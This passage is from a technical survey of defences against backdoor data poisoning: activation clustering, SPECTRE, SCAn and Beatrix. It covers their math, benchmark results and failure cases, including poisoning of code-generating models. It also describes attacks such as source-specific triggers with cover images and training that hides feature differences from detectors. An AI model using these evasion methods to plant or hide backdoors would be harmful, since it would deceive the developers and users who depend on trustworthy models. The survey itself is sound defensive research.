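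The files are hard to interpret without the settings that produced them. One of the toolbox's automatic rules, "smaller", marks the smaller cluster as poison, so applying it to every class flags part of each one, whether or not the class is poisoned. The toolbox offers ICA, PCA and a third compression method, while BackdoorBench, a benchmark with its own implementation, uses PCA.

Such choices can greatly change the result. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* applied several variants of the method to the same type of code-writing model, trained on clean data. One variant wrongly flagged 1% of the samples and another 61%. When the study added insecure code without a trigger, no variant had an F1 score above 0.40 (out of 1) on any of the three models, even with 20% of the training set poisoned.

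Some newer defences use activation clustering as one component. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), designed for many parties training a model together without pooling their data, flags a sample if either activation clustering or spectral signatures does. Requiring both to agree can miss poisoned samples that clustering alone would catch. In one run on small chest X-rays, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* found that clustering alone caught every poisoned image with no false alarms, while requiring agreement caught only 61.7%.

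### A malware classifier

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, ran the toolbox's version on a network that classifies Android apps as benign or malicious. Their attacker wants one malware family to pass as benign, and poisons 0.1% of the benign training apps without changing their labels or any of the malware in the training set. For each of three malware families, they trained one model on clean data and one on poisoned data.

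| Class and training data | Share in the smaller cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign apps, clean | 43%, 31%, 32% | 0.11, 0.13, 0.12 |
| Benign apps, 0.1% poisoned | 30%, 26%, 44% | 0.13, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Malware, never poisoned | 4% in all six models | 0.34 to 0.36 |

With the 35% limit, the size test flags the benign class in two of the three poisoned models, but also in two of the three clean ones. It flags the malware class every time. The silhouette scores don't distinguish poisoned models from clean ones either. Scores for benign apps fall between 0.10 and 0.15 with or without poison, and the highest scores belong to the unpoisoned class. Even the two correct alarms would be of little use, because the flagged clusters contain 26% and 30% of the benign apps, so at best about one flagged app in 260 is poisoned.

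The researchers suspect that their attack broke three assumptions of activation clustering. The method assumes that poisoned samples come from another class and carry a false label, but the poisoned samples in this attack were benign apps labelled as benign. The researchers therefore skipped exclusionary reclassification, because a retrained network would probably classify the removed apps as benign, and the test would then treat them as clean. The backdoor also works for only one malware family, which may leave a weaker trace in the activations than a backdoor that works for any malware.

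The third assumption is that clean samples of one class are hard to separate. The malware in this dataset comes from 400 families, and k-means found a distinct group among them even when no samples were poisoned. The researchers did not test the three explanations separately, but only the variety within the classes can account for the false alarms on the clean models.

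## SPECTRE and robust covariance estimation

Spectral signatures can miss poisoned images that differ from clean ones in a direction where the clean images vary little. SPECTRE, the detector of Hayase and colleagues, estimates how the clean images vary and rescales the data to even out that variation. This makes the spread that the poison adds much easier to detect.

### A direction the top singular vector misses

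Suppose each representation in a class consists of two numbers. Among the clean images, the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Poisoned images make up 2% of the class and differ from clean ones only in the second number, which averages 8 higher. This difference is eight times the standard deviation of the clean images, so a plot of the second number alone would show two separate groups.

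The gap raises the variance of the second number by 0.02 × 0.98 × 8², or about 1.25, to about 2.25. The variance of the first number is still 100, so the top singular vector points along the first axis, where the two groups look the same. A defender who removes the 3% of the class with the highest scores catches about 3% of the poisoned images, no better than removing images at random.

Whitening rescales the data so that the clean images have equal variance in every direction. In this example, it divides the first number by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances of the mixed class become 1 and 2.25, so the top singular vector now points along the second axis. Most clean images lie within two units of the centre along that axis, while the poisoned ones lie about eight units out.

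The defender doesn't know which images are clean and so cannot compute the clean variances. Dividing the two numbers by their standard deviations over the whole class, 10 and 1.5, would make both variances exactly 1, and no direction would stand out. The poisoned images would still lie further from the centre, with an average squared distance about 27 higher than that of clean images. That excess is easy to see in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the squared distances of bell-shaped clean data average about 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so an excess of 27 would often go unnoticed.

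### Estimating the clean part of a mixed class

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are corrupt. In one dimension, the median is a robust substitute for the mean. In many dimensions, the classical robust estimators take too long to compute, and the fast approximations become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. SPECTRE uses a faster algorithm that repeatedly discards suspicious points, from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017).

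To estimate the mean, the algorithm assumes that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. It finds the direction of greatest variance and, if the variance there is close to 1, returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it looks for a distance beyond which there are more points than a bell curve would allow, discards those points and starts again.

The covariance is harder to estimate because there is no known variance to compare with. The algorithm instead uses the fact that, in bell-shaped data, the covariance determines how many points should lie far out. In the example, a bell curve with a variance of 2.25 would put fewer than one point in a million as far out as the middle of the poisoned group, but about 1% of the class lies at least that far out. The algorithm discards such points and recomputes the covariance until the share of points far out matches that of a bell curve with the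 same covariance.

SPECTRE estimates both the mean and the covariance, but estimating either seems to require the other first. It therefore pairs the samples and subtracts one member of each pair from the other, which cancels the unknown mean. It estimates the covariance from these differences, uses it to whiten the original data, and then estimates the mean. Some points are discarded for these estimates, but SPECTRE still scores every image in the class.

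Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the estimates are accurate if the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard bell curve in d dimensions. Let Σ be the true clean covariance, Σ̂ the estimate and ε the corrupted share. With a number of samples on the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, the following holds with a probability of at least 90%:

‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖ ≤ C ε log(1/ε)

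The left side is zero when the estimate is perfect, and C is a constant. The bound does not grow with the number of dimensions. If the covariance is known, estimating the mean takes on the order of d/ε² samples.

The CIFAR-10 representations that Hayase and colleagues used have 4,096 dimensions. With 5% poison, d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion, while a class has about 5,000 images. The covariance matrix contains 8.4 million distinct numbers. Memory is also a problem, because a straightforward version of the algorithm stores d⁴ numbers, or about 280 trillion.

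SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to k dimensions, where k is at most about 100 in the published tests. This makes the computation feasible but does not meet the theorem's sample-size requirement. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 5,000 images with 5% poison are enough for only about three dimensions.

In practice, far fewer samples can be enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their covariance estimator in up to 100 dimensions. At 100 dimensions, they used 20,000 samples, 5% of them corrupt, and the error was only about 0.0001 larger than when they used the clean samples alone. However, their clean samples were exactly Gaussian, and a network's representations may not be.

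### The quantum entropy score

For a given class, SPECTRE takes these steps:

1. Subtract the class mean from each representation and project the result onto the class's top k singular vectors.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with the robust algorithm.
3. Whiten all the images by subtracting the estimated mean and multiplying by Σ̂^(−1/2).
4. Give each image a quantum entropy score.
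5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images.

The score in step 4 combines two simpler ones. The first is the squared distance from the centre, which counts every direction equally. The second is the squared distance along the top singular vector, as in spectral signatures. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) explains how each can fail. The first score misses a group of outliers that share a small shift in one direction but are not unusually far from the centre. When several groups are shifted in different directions, the second score finds only the group along the top one.

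Their solution is to spread the weight over several directions and give more to those with more variance. SPECTRE uses a variant of their formula. For an image with whitened representation x, the score is

τ = xᵀQx / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)).

Here S is the covariance matrix of the whitened data (measured around the estimated clean mean), I is the identity matrix, ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^λ. A direction with variance 1, as for clean data, therefore gets a weight of 1, and the direction with the largest variance gets e^α. Dividing by tr(Q) makes the weights add to 1.

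At α = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by k. As α goes to infinity, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues always use α = 4, which Dong and colleagues had found to be a good rule of thumb. In the two-dimensional example, this gives the second axis 98% of the weight, and poisoned images score about 64 on average, compared with 1 for clean ones. If the example had 99 directions with variance 1 rather than a single one, the poisoned direction would still get about 36% of the weight, compared with 1% at α = 0.

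(The name comes from the original derivation. Among all ways to divide the weight, the score uses the one that maximises α times the average variance plus the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum mechanics that is larger when the weight is more spread out. The method has no other connection to quantum physics.)

Hayase and colleagues compared values of α on three attacks, which differ in how many trigger pixels the attacker uses. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal.

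| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisoned images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the poisoned images were spread widely in many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees off the line between the two group means. Distance from the centre worked well there, but distance along the top direction did not. In the last row, only one direction was useful, and giving the others equal weight diluted its signal.

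Dong and colleagues also found that their score needs whitened data, but they had clean data to whiten with. For CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 fresh images. SPECTRE replaces that trusted sample with a robust estimate, so defenders can use it even if they have no data known to be clean.

### Choosing k and the target class

No fixed number of dimensions, k, works for every attack. If k is too small, the projection discards the direction that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. In a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues needed at least 85 dimensions. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the distribution of clean images is far from Gaussian, and the robust estimate breaks down. In a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, k had to be 55 or less, and at 60 the method could fail completely.

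The defender cannot check which k catches the most poison, so SPECTRE uses an indirect measure. For each k, it runs the detector, removes the flagged images and computes the covariance of those that remain. It then uses this covariance to whiten the whole class, including the flagged images, and averages the quantum entropy scores of all the images. If the detector has removed the poison, the covariance describes clean images, and the poisoned images get very high scores. If it has removed clean images, the remaining poison inflates the covariance, and the poisoned images get lower scores. SPECTRE chooses the k with the highest average.

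| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Share removed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| SPECTRE's rule | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k, chosen with knowledge of the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same measure identifies the target class. SPECTRE tries every class with every k and chooses the combination with the highest average score. It chose the right class in every experiment in which the attack succeeded more than 33% of the time.

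SPECTRE removes a quota of images from only the class with the highest average score, whereas spectral signatures removes a quota from every class. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set, Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed 750 clean images (1.5% of the set), a tenth as many as spectral signatures removed. It removed them because some class always has the highest average score, and the rule has no threshold below which it removes nothing. As with spectral signatures, the removals are therefore not evidence of an attack. The rule also assumes a single target class, so an attacker who plants two backdoors with different targets would keep at least one of them after a single run.

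As with spectral signatures, the defender must guess the number of poisoned images, and a guess that is too low leaves some in the dataset. Hayase and colleagues used the true number. In three pixel attacks, they also varied the number of images removed. The share of poisoned images caught changed little between removing the true number and removing twice that many.

### Pixels, waves and clean labels

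Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10. They helped activation clustering by specifying which of its two clusters contained the larger share of poison. The dirty-label attacks labelled trucks as deer. The target class contained 5,000 clean deer images and between 15 and 500 poisoned images, so 0.3% to 9.1% of it was poisoned.

With a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures failed between about 64 and 256 poisoned images. Below that range the attack itself hardly worked, and above it the method began to catch the poisoned images. SPECTRE worked within the range. With 250 poisoned images, it removed 249 and cut the attack success rate to 0.1%, while spectral signatures had barely lowered it. With 62, SPECTRE removed 59 and the rate fell from 33.1% to zero.

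The researchers then made the poison harder to find by splitting it up. In the two-pixel and three-pixel attacks, each poisoned training image carries only one of the pixels, but the test images carry all of them. The poison then forms several groups in the representations, and no single direction captures all of it. The periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image, and its two-wave version splits the poison in the same way. The table gives attack success rates on test images with the full trigger.

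| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 250 | 88.8% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 0.2% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| One wave | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
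| Two waves | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% throughout. Adding more poisoned images does not always make them easier to detect with the older method, spectral signatures. In the one-wave attack, it caught only 19 of 500 poisoned images.

SPECTRE also caught clean-label poison. Hayase and colleagues tested it on deer images poisoned with the attack of Tsipras and colleagues, using a small black-and-white patch in each corner as the trigger. They distorted the images in three ways, two based on small pixel changes and one that uses a generative network to blend images. In all twelve tests with at least 62 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed every one. The researchers did not retrain the networks afterwards, but no poisoned images remained to plant a backdoor. With 125 poisoned images,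 spectral signatures caught 1, 0 and 28 of them in the three versions.

When the attacks used 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE caught none of the images in any attack. However, these attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, so the misses would matter mainly to an auditor looking for evidence of tampering.

Results were less consistent when the researchers tried nine other pairs of classes, with one and three pixels and with 125 and 500 poisoned images. SPECTRE left at most seven poisoned images in any one-pixel test. But in the three-pixel tests with 125 poisoned images, it caught at most one of them for three of the nine pairs. When the attacker labelled dogs as cats, the attack success rate rose from 53.3% to 66.8% after removal and retraining. With 500 planes labelled as trucks, SPECTRE caught 374, and the backdoor still worked 57.6% of the time.

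Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer than the one they examined. If so, a defender would have to choose the right layer as well as the right k, and SPECTRE has no rule for choosing the layer. They also trained each network only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Other researchers have confirmed that SPECTRE does well against standard attacks. Qi and colleagues tested it with 150 poisoned images, and it caught at least 96% of them in six standard attacks, but only 6.9% in one adaptive attack and none in another. Some later comparisons make SPECTRE's task easier. In their 2026 tests of SCR, for example, Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images.

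### Removing one step at a time

To check that the robust estimate matters, Hayase and colleagues also ran two other versions of SPECTRE, one without whitening and one that whitened the data using the ordinary covariance of the whole class. The table shows how many poisoned images each version caught.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
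| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean labels, blended images | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening hides the direction of the poison, but it often still helps because the poisoned images tend to lie further from the centre. It was almost enough against the clean-label attacks. For the dirty-label attacks with 125 images, it caught about half of the poison at best, while robust whitening caught nearly all of it.

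### A proof for two bell-shaped groups

The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues concerns the estimated mean and covariance and does not show that SPECTRE finds the poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) prove such a result in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without sending their data to the central server. The server can run SPECTRE on the average representation that each client reports and exclude suspicious clients. Their theorem also covers ordinary datasets, with images in place of clients.

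The proof assumes that the clean and poisoned representations in the target class come from two Gaussian distributions, with a poisoned share of ε. After whitening, the poisoned group's variance must not exceed some ξ below 1 in any direction, which makes it narrower than the clean group. Let ρ be the distance between the two means in whitened units. For any chosen power m, there are constants c and c′ such that if

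ρ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most c′ε^m, with a probability of 90%. This requires ε to be small and the number of samples to be on the order of d²/ε³, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With m = 3, for example, a poisoned share of 1% falls to c′ times one in a million.

The proof first shows that robust whitening makes the clean variance nearly equal in every direction, so the gap between the clean and poisoned means determines the top singular vector. This vector aligns more closely with the gap when the means are further apart. Because Gaussian tails are thin, few poisoned samples then fall below the removal threshold.

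As the poison gets rarer, the required distance grows much more slowly than under the condition for spectral signatures. When the poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.1%, the distance required by the older condition rises about sevenfold, while √(log(1/ε)) rises by only about half. The growth is slower because whitening leaves only the clean spread along the gap relevant, and the Gaussian assumption rules out the heavy tails that the older proof had to allow for.

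The assumptions do not fit the experiments well. The proof covers only the score with α = ∞, whereas SPECTRE uses α = 4. In the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the poisoned group varied more than the clean group in many directions, which violates the condition on ξ, and the α = ∞ score missed 118 of the poisoned images. The sample requirement is also unrealistically large. Wang and colleagues ran SPECTRE as a baseline with 32 dimensions and 50 clients per training round, but with 15% of the clients malicious, d²/ε³ is about 300,000. The theorem explains why robust whitening can work, but a developer could not cite it as a guarantee for a particular dataset.

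Wang and colleagues also show that the robust estimate is necessary under the same assumptions. They construct a case in which the clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poison sits at a single point along that direction. Without whitening, the top singular vector can be almost at right angles to the poison, so the poison projects near the centre. The filter then removes only clean samples, which raises the poisoned share. Whitening with the ordinary, non-robust covariance gives all directions equal variance, so the top singular vector is no better than a random direction.

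Their experiments also show that filtering can fail when a developer keeps training the same model on new data, because no filter catches everything and a little poison gets through in each round. SPECTRE alone could not stop the backdoor when 15% of clients were malicious. The attack success rate was 99.0% after 1,200 rounds on handwritten characters and 75.8% in a similar test on CIFAR-10. Even with 3% malicious clients, the rate on handwritten characters approached 100% over 12,000 rounds.

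To prevent this build-up, Wang and colleagues train a second model from scratch on filtered data and stop before it can learn the backdoor. They use this second model only for inputs that the main model assigns to the target class. With 15% malicious clients, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.7% on the handwritten characters and 1.4% on CIFAR-10.

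## SCAn and Beatrix: comparing each class with a model of clean variation

SPECTRE has to use the possibly poisoned class itself to estimate how clean images vary, whereas SCAn and Beatrix use a trusted sample. Researchers developed SCAn and Beatrix in response to attacks that weaken the signal earlier detectors use. SCAn targets triggers that work only on certain classes, and Beatrix targets triggers that differ from image to image.

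### Triggers that work only on chosen classes

In a standard dirty-label attack, the backdoor depends very little on the rest of the picture. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Demon in the Variant* on GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 German traffic-sign images in 43 classes. They stamped a trigger on 200 images from a single class and gave them the target label. The trained model put 54.6% of triggered images from all classes in the target class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the figure was 98.7%. The network had learned to treat the trigger as sufficient, so triggered images have similar representations whatever else they show, and earlier detectors look for the group that these representations form.

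A source-specific attack works only on inputs from chosen source classes. In face recognition, for example, a trigger could make the system identify one dishonest administrator as the chief executive but have no effect on anyone else who wears it. Tang and colleagues achieve this by adding cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the stop-sign example, the attacker would add stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits and stickered warning signs labelled as warnings. The network then has to learn the combination of a sticker and a stop sign rather than the sticker alone.

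The attack requires very few cover images. When poisoned stop-sign-type images made up 2% of the GTSRB training set and cover images 0.1%, the backdoor worked on 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

Cover images also make the poison harder to find. Responding strongly to the sticker alone would cause errors on the cover images, so training discourages it, and the poisoned images move closer to the clean ones. Tang and colleagues tested activation clustering on 1,376 GTSRB models for each kind of attack, setting the silhouette threshold to catch 95% of the target classes. The method wrongly flagged none of the clean classes under the standard attack, but 77.5% under the source-specific one.

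### An identity plus a shared variation

SCAn (short for statistical contamination analyzer) relies on the fact that an attacker who poisons one class can hardly change how images vary across all the others. It models each representation r in class t as

r = μₜ + e,

where μₜ is the identity of the class and e is the variation of the individual image. For traffic signs, the identity is the design of the sign, and the variation includes lighting and viewing angle. SCAn assumes that e has the same distribution in every class. The intuition comes from face recognition, where a smile changes different people's faces in much the same way.

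SCAn assumes that both parts, identity and variation, follow normal distributions with unknown covariances. It estimates these covariances from the trusted sample with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm uses the current covariances to divide each representation into the two parts, recomputes the covariances from the result, and repeats. The important output is S, the covariance of the variation.

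A poisoned class has two identities, μ₁ for the clean images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same variation around each. To find them, SCAn takes these steps for every class:

1. Assign each image to one of two groups at random.
2. Estimate the mean of each group.
3. Compute the direction v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which best separates two groups with covariance S.
4. Reassign each image to the group whose mean is nearer along v, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

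This is nearly the same as running k-means on whitened data. The whitening serves the same purpose as in SPECTRE, but the covariance comes from trusted images of all classes.

### Testing for a second group

SCAn then uses a likelihood-ratio test to ask how much better two groups fit the class than one. The statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all images in the class, μ is the class mean and μⱼ is the mean of the image's own group. In the earlier toy example, if S has the real signs' variance of 0.5 in each direction, J is 102.4 for the class with two stickered stop signs. For the eight real signs alone it is 8. It is above zero even without poison because two means always fit at least as well as one.

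SCAn therefore compares the classes with one another. It takes the median of J across all classes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the classes' values from that median. The final score is

J* = |J − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

and SCAn flags a class if J* exceeds e², or about 7.39. (Tang and colleagues first rescale J to resemble a standard bell curve, but the rescaling cancels out.)

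The score depends heavily on the number of poisoned images. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that for n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned images, J is about n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the squared whitened distance between the two means. With 5,000 clean images, this multiplier is 833 if there are 1,000 poisoned images, but about 50 if there are 50. As with activation clustering, a smaller poisoned group must therefore lie further from the clean images to stand out.

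### How well SCAn works

To compare SCAn with activation clustering, Tang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images as the trusted sample. At a threshold that caught 95% of the target classes in the source-specific attack, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering wrongly flagged 21.1% on CIFAR-10.

SCAn can work with much less trusted data. Against a single source-specific attack on GTSRB, it needed only 0.3% of the dataset, or fewer than three images per class. It also worked when up to 17% of the trusted images were contaminated. An attacker can force SCAn to use more trusted data by targeting many classes at once, because this raises the median. With trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes when there were eight triggers. With 21 triggers, it needed trusted data equal to 18% of the training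 set.

However, these tests used many poisoned images. The attacker added 800 to a GTSRB class, when GTSRB classes average about 900 images, and 1,000 to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, instead tried to use the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. The table gives their results for the source-specific attack, averaged over three runs.

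| Detector | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false-positive rate | GTSRB: detection rate | GTSRB: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 25.3% | 4.4% | 98.7% | 25.3% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 4.5% | 99.5% | 9.6% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 2.0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 1.6% | 100% | 2.6% |

None of these detectors worked on both datasets. The two oldest caught nearly all the poison on GTSRB, so cover images do not always hide it. SCAn's results fit its assumption that classes vary in similar ways, which plausibly holds for traffic signs but not for birds and trucks.

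The poison rate does not fully explain the difference from the original results. Yang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark used the same numbers of poisoned and cover images on CIFAR-10 as Tang and colleagues, but SCAn still failed to identify the target class. The benchmark also used a different network and only 300 trusted images, either of which may have affected the result.

SCAn also raises false alarms on clean data. Tang and colleagues put the chance of a clean class exceeding the threshold at less than one in a billion, but in Qi and colleagues' tests, SCAn flagged 2.4% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set. SCAn detected none of the poisoned samples in two adaptive attacks, although Tang and colleagues had failed to evade it by adjusting the trigger for 10,000 rounds.

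### Which features fire together

Some attacks give every image its own trigger. The attacker trains a second network to produce a pattern for each image, and the pattern does not work on other images. When Ma and colleagues put triggers on the wrong images, the models still classified 81% to 96% of them correctly. Without a common pattern, the mean of the poisoned images may be close to that of the clean ones, and SCAn only measures differences between means.

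Beatrix looks at combinations of features instead. A layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern at every position in the image. If v is the table of activations, with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ.

The entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. It is large when both channels respond strongly at the same positions.

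Suppose there are two channels and two positions. For a clean image, the activations are (3, 1) in channel 1 and (1, 3) in channel 2. The two diagonal entries are 3² + 1² = 10, and the entry for the pair is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. For a poisoned image, both channels have activations (3, 1). The diagonal entries are still 10, but the entry for the pair rises to 3×3 + 1×1 = 10. Each channel's average activation is 2 in both images, so a detector that used only the averages would miss the difference.

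Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p),

which raise every activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each entry at the end. This gives more weight to strong activations. At p = 4, the entry for the pair is 3.6 for the clean image and 9.0 for the poisoned one, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.7. Ma and colleagues found little improvement beyond the fourth order and used orders one to four in most tests.

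### Scoring an image against its class

With 512 channels and four orders, each image has about 525,000 distinct Gram entries. Beatrix typically has 30 trusted images per class, far too few to estimate how so many numbers vary together. It therefore treats every entry separately. For each class, it computes the entry's median and MAD over the trusted images and accepts any value within 10 MADs of the median. A value s outside this range gets a deviation of

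(s − max)/max if it is too high, or (min − s)/min if it is too low,

where min and max are the ends of the range. The image's score is the average deviation over all entries. In the two-channel example, if clean images have a median of 6 and a MAD of 0.2 for the pair, the range is 4 to 8. The poisoned image's value of 10 has a deviation of 0.25, and its first-order score is 0.25/3, or about 0.08.

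The defender sets the threshold by repeatedly holding back some of the trusted images and scoring them against the rest. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores, for example, accepts 95% of clean images.

To decide whether a class is poisoned, Beatrix divides it into images above and below the threshold and uses a kernel test to measure how much the two groups differ. The test compares whole distributions without assuming that they are bell-shaped. Beatrix then compares the classes by median and MAD, with the same cut-off of e² as SCAn. When Ma and colleagues replaced the kernel test with a distance based on bell curves, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to 15.4%.

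In a test of this class-level decision on 43 GTSRB models with per-image triggers, each with a different target class, Beatrix found 41 of the target classes and wrongly flagged 6 of the 1,806 clean ones. SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix found all ten target classes, with two false alarms, and SCAn found four, with three false alarms. With ordinary triggers, the two methods had almost equal F1 scores on GTSRB, 96.8% and 96.2%.

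Beatrix still identified the target class with only eight trusted images per class, and also when 5 of the 30 trusted images were poisoned. But it needs trusted images for every class, whereas SCAn can pool them across classes.

### Cleaning a dataset and screening inputs

Both methods can also run after training, to screen each new input to the finished model. Screening can stop an attacker from using the backdoor even if the defender never sees the training data, but it leaves the backdoor in the model and does not identify the poisoned training samples.

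Beatrix suits this task better than SCAn. SCAn has to re-estimate the two groups for every input, which took 13.6 seconds in the tests by Ma and colleagues, compared with 35 microseconds for Beatrix. SCAn also looks for a group of triggered inputs, and Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 of them before it can reliably detect more, whereas Beatrix can score the first one.

When each image had its own trigger, Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered inputs on GTSRB and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of the inputs it flagged carried triggers, but so did half of all test inputs. If only 1% of inputs carried triggers, about one in six flagged inputs would have one. Beatrix did less well on speech and text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 77.5% of triggered speech recordings and, in two text attacks, 89.8% and 75.2% of triggered texts.

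An attacker who controls training can also teach the model to hide the difference. Ma and colleagues did this by penalizing any gap between the Gram matrices of clean and triggered images. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut Beatrix's detection rate to 51.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the backdoor still worked on 94.6% of triggered inputs and accuracy on clean images was 89.8%. A stronger penalty reduced detection to 14.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 69.5%.

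A method that screens inputs well may not clean a dataset well. The main attack Ma and colleagues used trains the trigger generator together with the classifier, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. *ASSET* (2023) used Beatrix to filter CIFAR-10 training sets, with 1,000 clean images for calibration. Beatrix's detection rate averaged 70.4% over seven attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

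| Attack | Poisoned share of the whole set | Detection rate | Attack success before removal | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | 5% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 55.6% |
| Second picture blended in | 5% | 67.9% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Slight warping | 10% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Invisible per-image pattern | 1% | 73.4% | 92.6% | 17.0% |
| Clean labels, distorted images | 1% | 91.2% | 100% | 4.1% |
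| Clean labels, hidden trigger | 1% | 69.8% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Clean labels, optimised trigger | 0.05% | 12.0% | 99.7% | 90.4% |

In the pasted-patch attack, Beatrix removed all but 155 of the 2,500 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

### Classes with natural subgroups

SCAn's assumption fails if one class varies in a way the others do not. A class that naturally contains two kinds of image looks like a mixture of two groups, which is what the test is meant to detect. In a large face dataset, Tang and colleagues saw higher scores for people with both baby and adult photos, though these scores were still well below those of poisoned classes.

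Natural subgroups can also draw the split away from the poison. If a class of 5,000 images divides evenly into two natural kinds, the multiplier in J is 1,250, compared with 50 for 50 poisoned images. A natural gap of 2 standard deviations then counts as much as a poisoned gap of 10. *ASSET* describes the same problem for two-group mixtures in general, which tend to split the clean data when it has several peaks and there is little poison. The variation may not be normally distributed either. Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features they examined failed a standard normality test.

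Beatrix lets every class vary in its own way, but it has trouble with subgroups too. Suppose a Gram entry is near 6 for 24 of the 30 trusted images and near 14 for the other six. The median and MAD largely ignore the minority, so the accepted range might be 4 to 8, and every clean image of the rarer kind would fall outside it. If the two kinds were equally common, the median would be about 10 and the MAD about 4, making the range so wide that almost any poisoned image would fit. An auditor would therefore need to see both the flags and how the developer chose the trusted images.

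Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix with more varied clean data by randomly changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the trusted images. Beatrix still identified the target class when they altered all 30 images. These changes affect colour and lighting but do not create subgroups with different shapes or objects.

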